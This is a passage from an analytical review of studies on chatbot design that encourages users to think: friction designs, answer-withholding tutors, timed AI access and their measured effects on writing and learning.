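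Comfort is also valuable in itself. After a bereavement or a humiliating day at work, people may need to feel understood before they can think about anything else, and they may have no decision to make. A chatbot has more reason to challenge users when they are about to act on its answer, when someone else will bear the consequences, or when their account leaves an obvious question unanswered.

A chatbot can also validate a feeling without endorsing what the person did. It could tell the office manager that filling a rota at short notice is stressful, then ask whether the colleague had a reason for not wanting Fridays. Cheng and colleagues did not test a reply like this. Their disagreeing chatbot was polite and empathic, but they instructed it to maintain that the user was in the wrong.

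Some evidence suggests that considerate disagreement from a chatbot can make people more open to other views. Slachmuijlder describes two experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel, in which 1,035 American adults discussed strongly held political positions with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt. Another hedged its claims and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third also paraphrased what the participant had said and asked questions. People who talked to the third version had less extreme views and more intellectual humility afterwards, and were more willing to discuss the subject with someone who disagreed.

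A person's political opinion is easier to moderate than their belief about who was at fault in their own quarrel. A chatbot can also draw on public facts when it argues about energy policy. In the rota example, the most useful reply might be to suggest that the manager ask the colleague.

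## Six ways of adding effort to a chat, and assistants that ask questions

If people skip thinking for themselves because chatbots are so easy to use, one remedy is to make chatbots slightly harder to use. Interface designers usually remove obstacles, but in *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould, Cecchinato and colleagues (2016) argued that some are worth adding because a small obstacle, which they call a microboundary, can interrupt "mindless" automatic behaviour.

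Designers have tried adding effort mostly on phones and social media. Some apps make people watch a breathing animation or rotate the phone three times before a distracting app opens. Chen and Gero (2026) review this work in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* and report that such obstacles have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling but also annoyed people. An obstacle on a social media app can succeed by making someone give up and close the app, but a chatbot with added friction still has to be useful.

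Cognitive forcing, which makes people reason about a decision before they see or accept a computer's advice, is a closer precedent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. People either made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's suggestion did.

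However, the designs that helped people perform better were not the ones they trusted and preferred. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited more than others. The people most likely to accept an answer without examining it may therefore gain the least.

Later researchers applied the idea to text and code. In work that Chen and Gero describe, Joshi and Vogel found that people felt more ownership of AI-written text when they had written longer prompts, so they built a submit button that people had to hold down longer if their prompt was short. Kazemitabaar and colleagues made learners explain AI-written code, or predict what it would do, before using it. Zhi, Kumar and Lee found that starting a task alone could lead to better critical thinking than having a chatbot from the beginning, if people had enough time.

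### Six designs, three mechanisms

Most of these studies tested one kind of obstacle on one kind of task. To compare several kinds, Chen and Gero collected 73 designs from 24 recent papers and found that most either require more of the user, restrict access to the content, or change what the system produces. They then built two GPT-4o chatbots for each of these three approaches.

| Mechanism | Design | How it works |
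|---|---|---|
| Asking more of the user | Think Multiplier | The prompt must have at least 20 words, and the reply is at most about half as long as the prompt |
| Asking more of the user | User Echo | After sending a prompt, the user writes a tentative answer; the chatbot comments on it and then adds ideas |
| Restricting access | Hold Reveal | The reply is blurred unless the user holds down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together |
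| Restricting access | Timer Lockout | The user moves a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds and cannot copy it |
| Reshaping output | Less is More | Each reply is one sentence long |
| Reshaping output | Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with Socratic questions |

They rejected several other ideas, such as shaking the text or capitalising letters at random, because these made replies hard to read without directing anyone's attention to the task.

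Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs, one with each of the six designs, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. Each paragraph had to be 50 to 80 words long, on a subject that needed no research, such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. After each one, participants rated their workload and their sense of ownership. After an interview and 50 simple arithmetic problems, they tried to write down everything they remembered of their paragraphs. The researchers scored their recall from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

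### Slower than writing with no AI

Chen and Gero report differences from the ordinary chatbot, and the table adds these to the ordinary chatbot's averages. For workload, the table shows only the increase over the ordinary chatbot, measured by a standard questionnaire covering mental and physical demand, effort, frustration and performance.

| Condition | Minutes | Ownership (1–5) | Recall (0–1) | Added workload |
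|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.38 | – |
| Writing alone | 4.5 | 4.7 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| Elenchus | 6.1 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 5.6 |
| Think Multiplier | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0.61 | 5.7 |
| Less is More | 5.2–5.4 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| Timer Lockout | 5.2–5.4 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 5.7 |
| Hold Reveal | 5.2–5.4 | 3.0 | 0.61 | 4.6 |
| User Echo | 5.2–5.4 | 3.0 | 0.45 | 2.1 |

All six designs increased ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot, and all but User Echo significantly improved recall. Elenchus, the Socratic design, had the largest gain in recall, at 0.40. All six also took longer and felt like more work.

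The friction designs compare much less favourably with writing alone. All six took longer on average than writing without AI, and none matched it for recall or ownership. Five also felt like more work; the exception was User Echo, the only design that did not significantly improve recall over the ordinary chatbot. Chen and Gero tested the designs statistically against the ordinary chatbot, not against writing alone, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But on these figures, someone who wanted to remember a short paragraph and feel that it was their own would have done best to write it without AI.

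The task partly explains this. A chatbot can't help much with a 60-word opinion, and participants probably spent some of the extra time learning six unfamiliar interfaces. Friction might compare better in a longer task that needs outside information, such as the memo on the four-day week. Chen and Gero also didn't grade the paragraphs, so the study can't show whether the extra minutes produced better arguments.

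Recall is a weak measure here, as it was in the MIT essay study. Elenchus supplies no sentences to copy, so its users were more or less writing alone while answering questions. That could explain why their recall and ownership came closest to the figures for writing alone. The questions may also have improved their thinking, but a memory test wouldn't measure that. Some people using Timer Lockout may likewise have remembered more because they gave up on the chatbot, and one said of that design, "I just wrote it myself."

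In an easier test, participants had to identify which of four sentences they had written. With the ordinary chatbot, 63% chose correctly. Only Less is More and Elenchus produced a significant improvement, to about 100% and 96%. These two designs most directly prevented the chatbot from supplying a finished paragraph.

Asking for the user's opinion first, as User Echo does, may not be enough. Participants contributed their own ideas, and in the interviews they named User Echo more often than all but one of the other friction designs as giving them the greatest sense of ownership. But the chatbot could then write fairly complete prose for them to adopt. Think Multiplier kept its replies shorter than the user's text throughout, and recall improved. Chen and Gero suggest that people need to stay involved after their first contribution, though the two designs differ in too many ways to confirm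 this. The next section discusses a design that ties the chatbot's help to the writer's own draft.

### How people got round the constraints

Some participants changed how they worked in ways the designers would presumably welcome. When the chatbot replied with one sentence at a time, participants sent an average of six messages, compared with two to the ordinary chatbot. One asked in turn for a thesis, a first claim, an explanation, evidence and examples. Another asked separately about the advantages of nuclear power, its disadvantages and how to overcome them. An office manager who worked this way would at least have to decide what the memo needed next.

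Other participants met the requirement without doing the thinking it was supposed to prompt. Think Multiplier had checks against repetition, but one person still padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters. Another pasted the chatbot's earlier replies into new prompts to make them longer. With the two designs that restricted access, people asked for very short replies they could take in before the text disappeared. This was sensible, but it had more to do with managing the interface than with thinking about the subject.

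A word count is easy to satisfy this way because software can measure length much more easily than thought. Stricter checks would stop the repeated letters but also reject some good short questions. Outside an experiment, people can more simply open a different chatbot. Chen and Gero acknowledge that motivated users can avoid most friction, and they suggest designing kinds of friction that people would choose to leave on, as with the study modes discussed later. They also built a prototype that blocks nothing and displays the length of the session and how much of the text came from the user and how much from the chatbot, but they did not test it in this experiment.

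### Questions with and without advice

A chatbot could also prompt thinking through its replies. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023), in *Thinking Assistants*, tested whether it should do this with questions, advice or both. They asked 80 people which would matter more to them over the next five years, professional success or work-life balance. One group wrote their thoughts in an empty text box. The others spent at least five minutes with a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice, or did both.

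In one example, a participant asked how to decide. The questioning chatbot asked which values were most important to them. The advice chatbot sent a long numbered list of strategies. The chatbot that combined both approaches suggested that the participant consider what gave them satisfaction and what they could compromise on for a while, then asked which parts of their life were "non-negotiable".

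Two raters counted the distinct reasons and decision strategies in each conversation or diary. People with the combined chatbot produced significantly more than any other group (p < 0.001). They also revealed more about themselves than people who only received advice. Questions alone had no significant advantage over advice or the empty text box, and some participants found them hard to answer. One complained that the questions "weren't really going anywhere". In the advice group, 8 of 20 people thought the messages were too long and packed with information.

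This fits the study by Sabouri and colleagues, in which Socratic questions didn't significantly improve people's judgements of factual claims. A question such as "What do you value?" gives people nothing new to think about, and someone who is stuck may already have asked it themselves. But the question form may not be the problem. *It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people reasoned better when an AI phrased its explanations as questions instead of statements. Those questions gave people something specific to think about, as did the ones from the combined chatbot.

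The experiment by Park and colleagues measured the number of reasons people gave, not the quality of their decisions. Someone could list six reasons for putting their career first and still be wrong about what would make them happy. The combined chatbot also suggested considerations for people to discuss, so a higher count may partly reflect its contributions. The groups did not differ in how deeply they thought they had reflected or how much insight they felt they had gained. Park and colleagues argue that people judge their own thinking poorly, which is often true, but the extra reasons may also have made little difference to them.

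Park and colleagues then built Gradschool.chat, which asked prospective researchers about their interests and answered questions about particular professors. In one week of November 2023, 173 people had 223 conversations with it. Of 179 ratings, 116 (about 65%) were positive.

Most users treated the chatbot as a source of answers. In 150 of the conversations, they shared nothing about their own interests or experience, although the page invited them to start there. Some kept rewording a question to get a firmer answer, for example by asking the chatbot to rate how likely a professor was to want to work with them. People who discussed their own work sent about six messages, twice as many as the rest, and conversations about the user tended to get better ratings. These users may simply have been more interested from the start. One graduate student, however, took screenshots of the chatbot's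 questions to think about later.

### Objections attached to suggestions

Drosos and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, kept the AI's suggestions but added a short critique to each, which they call a "provocation". They tested provocations on shortlisting, a common office task in which someone chooses a few items from a long list.

Participants worked with a spreadsheet of either charity grant applications or films. The software suggested factors for ranking the rows, such as the amount of money a charity had requested, and participants could edit, apply or ignore each one. Half of the 24 participants also saw a provocation beside each factor. One provocation was that a larger grant might not have a greater impact, and another was that searching for words about children could miss projects that helped children indirectly.

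The best evidence that provocations helped comes from what people said as they worked. One participant hadn't considered that a new charity would have had no time to build up a record. After reading an objection about films, the same person decided that box-office takings measured popularity more than quality. Another realised that the spreadsheet lacked a factor they needed and added it. These specific changes of mind are more convincing than a general statement that the tool made someone think.

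The comparison between the groups provides much less support. Provocations had no significant effect on how varied the shortlists were, how often people voiced particular kinds of thought, how many actions they took or how much they trusted the system overall. People rated their own reflection slightly lower with provocations, but this difference wasn't significant either. With 12 people per group and two different tasks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Both groups also had to explain their choices aloud, which may have made everyone more reflective than they would be at work.

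People who saw provocations agreed significantly less that they had considered whether the AI's suggestion could be wrong (an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people who saw none). They also rated the system higher for providing "security". Seeing a criticism beside each suggestion may have led them to assume that somebody had already checked it. In the memo example, a chatbot that listed two weaknesses in its own draft could make the manager less likely to look for a third.

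This is only a possibility, because the researchers compared answers to at least 30 questions, and the answers to one or two would probably differ significantly by chance. But it is a reason to test such tools by planting errors that the objections don't mention. If people who saw provocations missed more of those errors than people who didn't, that would suggest the provocations had falsely reassured them.

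Participants also described when they would ignore provocations. One was used to skipping "fluff" warnings. Another thought provocations might put people off a "quick and dirty job" but would be very useful in a large project. Several took the films less seriously than the grants because little depended on them. A participant who knew more about the subject found that the objections only repeated what they already knew. A useful objection therefore has to be specific and new to the reader, which is harder to produce than a standard warning.

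### Chosen and imposed pauses

Most of these designs give the user little say over when to slow down. *Reflective Computing* (Akhtar, 2026), a review of 134 interactive systems from 1996 to 2026, found the same in other AI tools. Twelve of the systems helped people to write or make decisions with AI, and those that slowed people down usually imposed the pause. Only one of the 12 supported reflection over a longer period, and none used its appearance or layout to suggest a good moment to stop and think.

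Akhtar chose the 12 tools as examples of decision and writing aids, so they are not a fair sample of AI tools built for reflection. The review also gives them some credit for user control, because many writing assistants respond only when asked. However, people using these assistants can't choose to have a pause for thought between asking for help and receiving it.

The review argues that slowness is valuable only when people choose it. Across all 134 systems, those that let the user set the pace averaged 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 12 for other qualities that Akhtar associates with reflection, such as leaving the user to interpret an experience. Those where the system set the pace averaged 3.8. But two people assigned these scores based on descriptions of the designs. The scores don't show that users reflected more, so Akhtar's principle remains plausible but untested by this evidence.

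Relying on choice is also a problem because a manager who wants the memo finished before lunch is unlikely to switch on a pause, even if the memo needs one. Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with pauses that people would not necessarily have chosen. Imposed friction slows down people who would otherwise rush, but it also irritates them and encourages workarounds. Optional friction should irritate people less, but it may mostly attract those who already like to think things through.

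### When friction redirects thought

*AI as Friction for Reflection Support in Ideation* (Koch, Liao and Casiez, 2026) distinguishes a structured pause, which gives a person something to explain or decide, from an obstruction, which only slows them down. A tool for designers might ask why they are rejecting an idea before it disappears, or wait for them to commit to a direction before generating more images. Koch and colleagues present these examples as untested sketches and leave open how much friction is productive.

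Some of the effort that Chen and Gero's participants described went into operating the chatbot. When replies kept disappearing, one participant thought about how to cope with the lost information instead of developing their ideas. Another couldn't scroll through the text because Hold Reveal needed both hands. Elenchus increased mental demand more than any other design, but the participant who complained about disappearing replies found its questions "pretty helpful" for deciding what to think about.

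People also weigh the effort against what they get in return. Think Multiplier caused the largest rise in frustration, and one participant objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". But it made another participant think and write a lot, and that person felt that most of the points in the answer were their own.

The same question can help or annoy depending on when the chatbot asks it. One participant using Elenchus had already settled on an argument and wanted information to support it, so further questions got in the way. In the memo example, asking whether a four-day week means fewer hours or longer days would be useful before the manager has taken a position. Once the manager has worked that out and needs the formula for comparing sick-leave rates, the chatbot should provide it.

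In an interview in Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, the law professor Brett Frischmann points out that towns put speed bumps on certain residential streets, not on motorways or every five yards. A chatbot could be similarly selective, for example asking a question before it recommends a policy but not before it corrects a comma. But it would often have to guess what the user had already thought about. When Chen and Gero asked participants to describe the writing assistant they would like, many wanted to choose for themselves when it asked questions and when it helped directly.

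## A chatbot that drafts only after the writer has begun

Writers can choose when to ask a chatbot for questions and when to ask for text, but a program can also set the timing by checking what they have written so far. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested a design called Engage-to-Unlock, in which the assistant drafts text only after the user has stated a position and given a reason for it. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The 398 participants wrote about the four-day week, the subject of the office manager's memo.

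### How the lock works

The writer sees the source material, an essay editor and a chat window on one page.

1. A guiding assistant is available from the start. It asks about the writer's ideas and explains general principles of argument, but the researchers instructed it not to supply arguments or wording for the essay.
2. As the writer works, a classifier (here, a language model that labels parts of a text) checks the draft for a position and at least one claim that supports it.
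3. A circle shows progress. A complete position and a complete supporting claim count for 50% each, and a partial version of either counts for 25%.
4. At 100%, a banner announces that the assistant can now generate text. The writer stays with the guiding assistant until they choose to switch, and can switch back later.

The office manager could probably get past the lock by typing "We should try a four-day week because it will make hiring easier", even without ever opening the call logs. The lock therefore makes people commit to a view without making them examine it. Still, the chatbot's draft starts from the manager's idea, whereas in reactive writing the manager would start from the chatbot's.

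The guiding assistant, based on Gemini's Guided Learning mode, had unusually strict rules. It could not call an argument weak, ask a leading question or mention a counterargument that the writer had not already raised. When one participant asked which working-week strategy was best, it declined to say and asked what approaches the participant had noticed in the sources. They then discussed a Swedish trial, and the participant decided that tracking devices would have measured sleep better than the trial's diaries. Text generation unlocked after 29 minutes. The participant switched to it 18 minutes later, made no requests and submitted a 218-word essay.

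The log of that session shows a further condition for drafting that the paper's method section doesn't mention. The essay had to reach 200 words first, which was also the minimum length for the finished essay. If this rule applied to everyone, many writers had little left to draft by the time the chatbot could help.

### Four groups and two tasks

Su and colleagues randomly assigned their first participants to three groups. One wrote without AI, one used a standard chatbot that would generate text from the start, and one used Engage-to-Unlock. Everyone got summaries of four studies, two favourable to the four-day week and two critical, and wrote at least 200 words. The page blocked copying to and from other windows to discourage use of outside chatbots.

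A fourth group, recruited later, had the same guiding assistant, but each person got text generation after the same delay as a matched Engage-to-Unlock participant. If that participant had unlocked it after 11 minutes, the matched person also got it after 11 minutes, whether they had written a full argument or nothing. The researchers added this group because the lock both delays the drafting and ties it to the writer's own progress. If only the delay mattered, the two groups should have behaved alike.

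In the second task, participants read eight AI-written passages about the same four studies. They could consult the summaries but had no AI help. Four passages were sound, and the other four either misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Participants had to say whether each passage was flawed and, if so, how.

### More prompts and less AI text

| Group | People | Prompts sent | Share of essay taken from AI replies | Minutes writing | Minutes judging | Total minutes |
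|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 99 | – | – | 22.6 | 21.0 | 43.6 |
| Standard chatbot | 98 | 3.35 | 47% | 23.3 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
| Engage-to-Unlock | 107 | 7.70 | 27% | 28.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
| Copied unlock times | 94 | 5.40 | 25% | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 |

The Engage-to-Unlock group sent more than twice as many prompts as people who had the standard chatbot, and took much less of their text from the AI. They spent 4.8 minutes more writing and 4.8 minutes less judging the passages. Total time did not differ significantly between the groups.

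The number of prompts a writer sends is weak evidence of how much the writer thought. About 81% of the Engage-to-Unlock group's prompts went to the guiding assistant, and an assistant that withholds answers tends to need more turns. Some prompts also show little thought, such as "okay, thanks", which was one of the six in the conversation about the Swedish trial.

The difference in AI text is more informative, but the averages combine essays that contained AI text with essays that didn't. In the standard group, 71% of essays contained at least one run of eight or more words from the chatbot, compared with 47% in the Engage-to-Unlock group. Essays with AI text took roughly 66% of their words from the chatbot in the standard group and 59% in the Engage-to-Unlock group. So the lock mainly reduced the number of people who used the chatbot's text, and those who used it still relied on it heavily.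 Of the 98 people who unlocked text generation, only 46 then asked for any text. Another nine never met the criteria for unlocking it.

People who used Engage-to-Unlock reported more effort than people who used the standard chatbot (5.15 versus 4.47 out of 7), but not significantly more frustration or disruption. They also reported no more ownership of their essays, at least when asked whether they would be comfortable publishing them under their own names.

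The essays were about equally varied in all four groups, including the group without AI, although the researchers did not formally test this. The standard chatbot therefore had not made people's essays noticeably more alike, so there was little loss of variety for the lock to prevent. A set of 100 essays written entirely by the model varied far less than the essays from the four groups.

The Engage-to-Unlock essays, however, contained significantly fewer counterclaims than those written with the standard chatbot. This is unsurprising, because the lock requires only a position and a supporting claim, and the guiding assistant was not allowed to suggest an objection. A manager using it could unlock a draft, and perhaps finish the memo, without considering who would answer the phones on Fridays. Requiring an objection before unlocking might help, but the researchers didn't test that. They also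 counted the parts of each argument but didn't grade its quality, so it is unclear whether the extra writing time produced better essays.

### Judging the passages

Overall accuracy in the second task did not differ significantly between the groups. They judged 62% to 66% of the passages correctly, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

In the paper's most favourable accuracy result, Engage-to-Unlock participants correctly classified 90% of the errors they had detected, compared with 78% for the standard group. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, both groups noticed about 49 of every 100 flawed passages, and the Engage-to-Unlock group named the right kind of error in 44 of them, compared with 38 for the standard group. That difference was not statistically significant when measured across all flawed passages.

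Leaving out the missed flaws also makes the comparison less fair. Random assignment made the two groups of people similar, but they caught different sets of flaws, and one set may have been easier to classify. Someone who only guesses that a passage is flawed also has little idea what is wrong with it, so a group that guessed more would classify worse. The result is still encouraging, since people who can name an error are better able to correct it, but it doesn't show that the lock helps people catch more errors.

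Su and colleagues also report that the Engage-to-Unlock group had the highest accuracy per minute, but this mostly reflects their faster work, since overall accuracy was similar. The researchers suggest that the standard chatbot let people put off understanding the sources until they had to judge the passages.

The group without AI doesn't fit this explanation well. Its members did all the thinking for their essays themselves, yet they took 21.0 minutes to judge the passages, close to the standard group's 22.2. Alternatively, people may have had a rough idea of how long the session should take and hurried the second task after a long first one. But the group with copied unlock times also wrote for about 28 minutes and then hurried much less.

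### Delay or engagement?

The group with copied unlock times resembled the Engage-to-Unlock group in writing time, reported effort and share of AI text. Most of the change from the standard chatbot may therefore come from delaying the drafts, or from the guiding assistant both groups had, rather than from tying the drafts to the writer's progress. The Engage-to-Unlock group differed mainly in sending more prompts and judging the passages 2.9 minutes faster.

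Even those differences are uncertain. The researchers recruited the matched group separately, so its members may have differed from the others in ways that random assignment would have evened out. A timer fault also stopped the program from replaying events after 20 minutes, so 14 of the 94 never got text generation when they should have. Another 20 never got it because they submitted early or their counterpart had never unlocked it. The similar share of AI text is hard to interpret because more than a third of the matched group never had a chatbot that would draft for them.

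The progress circle may also have made some people in the matched group lose interest in the assistant. It replayed the other person's progress, so it could fill up while the writer did nothing or stay still while they worked. This could make the assistant seem to respond at random.

The matching did separate delay from engagement, though, because a fixed delay gives people time to think without making them use it. Of the 60 people who got text generation on a copied schedule, 38 had not yet written a position with a supporting claim when they got it, including 16 whose page was empty.

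### Performance without the AI

Su and colleagues did not test whether participants could write better on their own afterwards. The passages came shortly after the essay, concerned the same sources and called for judgement rather than writing. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo, 2026) came closer to testing later skill, although in reading rather than writing. In that study, 105 students read three texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. One group always had a chatbot, one never did, and the third had it only when a program made it available, based on how often the student had failed a question, how long they had spent and whether they had used AI on earlier texts.

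After an unrelated drawing activity, all the students took an unaided test with eight scored questions. Those with timed access averaged 5.11 correct answers, compared with 4.03 for those who always had the chatbot and 5.25 for those who never had it. Timed access thus avoided the loss that came with constant access, but it did not lead to higher scores than having no chatbot.

Students with timed access may have scored higher because they used the chatbot less, rather than because of when they could use it. They sent about 2.5 requests each, compared with 11.3 in the group with constant access, and 43% of them never used the chatbot. The researchers also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available, which probably made constant access look worse than it would in ordinary study. Everyone in a given session had the same kind of access, so differences between the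 nine sessions could also have affected the results.

### Three ideas before the chatbot

A chatbot can also stay locked until the writer has saved a set number of ideas, which is simpler than analysing them. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim, for example that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to save three ideas of their own before it appeared.

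People who began alone felt more ownership of the result than people who had GPT-4 from the start (4.99 against 3.97 out of 7), and more confidence in their own creativity. During the task, that confidence fell in the group with early access and hardly changed in the other. One person with early access complained that the AI's speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process".

People who began alone also had ideas less similar to the chatbot's. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign of originality, but their design partly guarantees the difference. The score included the first three ideas, which these people wrote before seeing the chatbot's suggestions. A better test would compare only the ideas people added after the chatbot appeared.

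The late group produced more ideas on average, 5.6 against 3.9, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). Their ideas were no more varied, and nobody rated how good they were. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that starting alone changes how people feel about their work, but much less that it improves the work.

### Ten minutes or thirty

People don't always have time to start alone. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied how much time participants had and when a chatbot became available. The 393 participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in return for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents of uneven quality, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign group's pamphlet, and wrote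 an essay justifying their decision.

Some participants had 10 minutes to work on their essays, and others had 30. They could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which had access to all the documents, for the first third of that time, the final third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for errors, invented facts and repetition.

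| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had the chatbot from the start did best when they had 10 minutes, but the order reversed when they had 30. With 10 minutes, early access was significantly better than late access but not significantly better than no access. With 30 minutes, none of the differences between pairs of groups was significant on its own.

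The firmer finding is that people who started alone gained more from the extra 20 minutes. They scored three to four points higher with 30 minutes than with 10, while those who started with the chatbot scored about one point higher. With ample time, people who had the chatbot throughout opened fewer documents while writing than people who never had it (2.4 against 3.6) and remembered less of them afterwards.

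This happened even though few people copied the chatbot's text. Many used it to summarise documents or check facts, which seems a sensible way to begin. Zhi and colleagues think the summaries fixed people's attention on certain documents and arguments, so people made less use of the remaining time. That is plausible, and it suggests a lock on drafting alone might be too narrow. Engage-to-Unlock avoids this problem because its guiding assistant doesn't summarise the sources either.

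Late access had a different benefit. When people had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of the 48 had argued only against the company's offer before they got the chatbot, then added an average of two points in favour of the offer that also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One finished a first draft, asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer, and added the reply's point that settling would bring immediate financial relief.

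This suggests a remedy for the missing counterclaims in the Engage-to-Unlock essays. Once the manager has a draft, the chatbot could list the strongest objections to it. Adding an objection from a list takes less thought than finding one, and people with late access to the chatbot did not score higher overall on their essays than people working alone. But the director's memo would at least mention the phones.

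### Who needs a lock

Some people start writing on their own even when the chatbot doesn't require it. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (Christenson, de Langis and colleagues, 2026), 24 students wrote a short essay with no chatbot, unlimited use of one, or a maximum of three prompts. Six of the eight students with unlimited use started writing before they asked the chatbot anything. Five of the eight with three prompts would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited use. The groups are tiny, and the limited chatbot also gave shorter and more general replies, so the cap on prompts may not explain the difference.

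A lock would change little for students who already write first. It matters more for someone who would otherwise paste in the assignment, but that person may have a deadline in ten minutes. Zhi and colleagues suggest that an application could ask users how much time they have, encourage those with plenty to start alone, and help the others immediately. However, a user who simply wanted the text could claim to be in a hurry.

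## Tutors and study modes

Pupils rarely need the answer to a textbook exercise, because the exercise exists for practice, whereas an office manager who asks for a memo usually needs it. Teachers can also decide which chatbot a class uses, so schools are a good place to test whether a chatbot that withholds answers protects learning.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) followed nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes through four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised.

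The researchers randomly assigned some classes to practise with only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's, or GPT Tutor, which looked the same but gave hints. Both tools ran on GPT-4 in autumn 2023, so the model is now very old.

| Practised with | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
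| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Each chatbot's score is the books-only average plus that chatbot's estimated effect. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but exam scores were about the same as with books alone. A rough calculation from the published margin of error suggests its true effect on the exam could be between a three-point drop and a two-point gain. GPT Tutor's hints therefore avoided the harm seen with GPT Base, but students did not clearly learn more than they did with books alone.

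Pupils with GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less than they would have without it, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had.

Practice and exam scores both counted towards pupils' grades, so copying an answer during practice earned marks. Pupils might copy less if practice didn't count.

### What the guarded version did differently

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the study's preprint by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions for both chatbots. Even GPT Base had instructions to tutor the pupil through the problem, but also to follow the pupil's instructions carefully. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base typically gave one.

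GPT Tutor's instructions contained the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes pupils often make and advice from teachers on how to respond. It was instructed never to give the full solution, and to ask what the pupil had done so far before helping. One exercise was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a pupil hadn't started, the tutor would ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If they thought the slope was 2, it would warn them to rearrange the equation first, which gives a slope of 2/3. It could reveal the next step to a pupil who was stuck, and it confirmed correct answers.

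The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld. The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues argue that copying caused most of the harm, because GPT Base's faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on scores on the matching exam problems.

For a problem that GPT-4 always got right, their statistical model estimates that exam scores fall by 3.5 points instead of 5.4, and the smaller figure is not statistically significant. Current models would get nearly all of these exercises right. So the trial is good evidence that the chatbot used in 2023 did harm, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that gives away correct answers.

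The pupils' messages support the copying explanation. Most of those with GPT Base asked for the answer or repeated the question at some point in a session. Pupils with GPT Tutor wrote more messages and spent 13% longer with it. Over the four sessions, more of them tried the problem themselves or asked for help with a step. They had little alternative, since the laptops couldn't open other websites and a teacher and another member of staff were in the room.

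### A physics tutor that beat a class

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found a more positive result. In consecutive weeks, 194 Harvard undergraduates studied two physics topics, surface tension and fluid flow, each learning one from an AI tutor and the other in class. The class used active learning, in which students work on problems together and then get feedback from the lecturer, so this was a harder test for the tutor than comparison with an ordinary lecture. Students still learned more from the tutor, and in less time.

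Much of the teaching was built into the tutor's design. According to KQED, students using it did the same activities as the class, and Kestin gave it the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. The tutor also had instructions to encourage students to think and try for themselves before it revealed an answer. It did eventually reveal answers, which GPT Tutor was never supposed to do.

No group used an ordinary chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how much the instruction to try first contributed. The teacher's notes or the chance to work alone at one's own pace may have mattered more. The trial also covered only two topics, so it doesn't show whether students would still prefer the tutor to a classroom, or learn as much from it, by the end of a year.

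### When immediate answers teach more

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) is a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. By the end of June 2026, they had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education and judged that 52 provided strong evidence of cause and effect. Many of the others are surveys or descriptions that did not set out to test an effect, so the small number mainly reflects how new the subject is.

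The reviewers conclude that students generally learn more when AI explains material or guides practice than when it does the work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. This pattern comes largely from comparing studies that had different students, tasks and tools. Even within a single study, students often chose how to use the AI. Contractor and Reyes found that students who mainly had AI draft their essays wrote better essays with it but lost that advantage on a later essay written without it. Because these students chose to use AI this way, they might already have differed from the rest.

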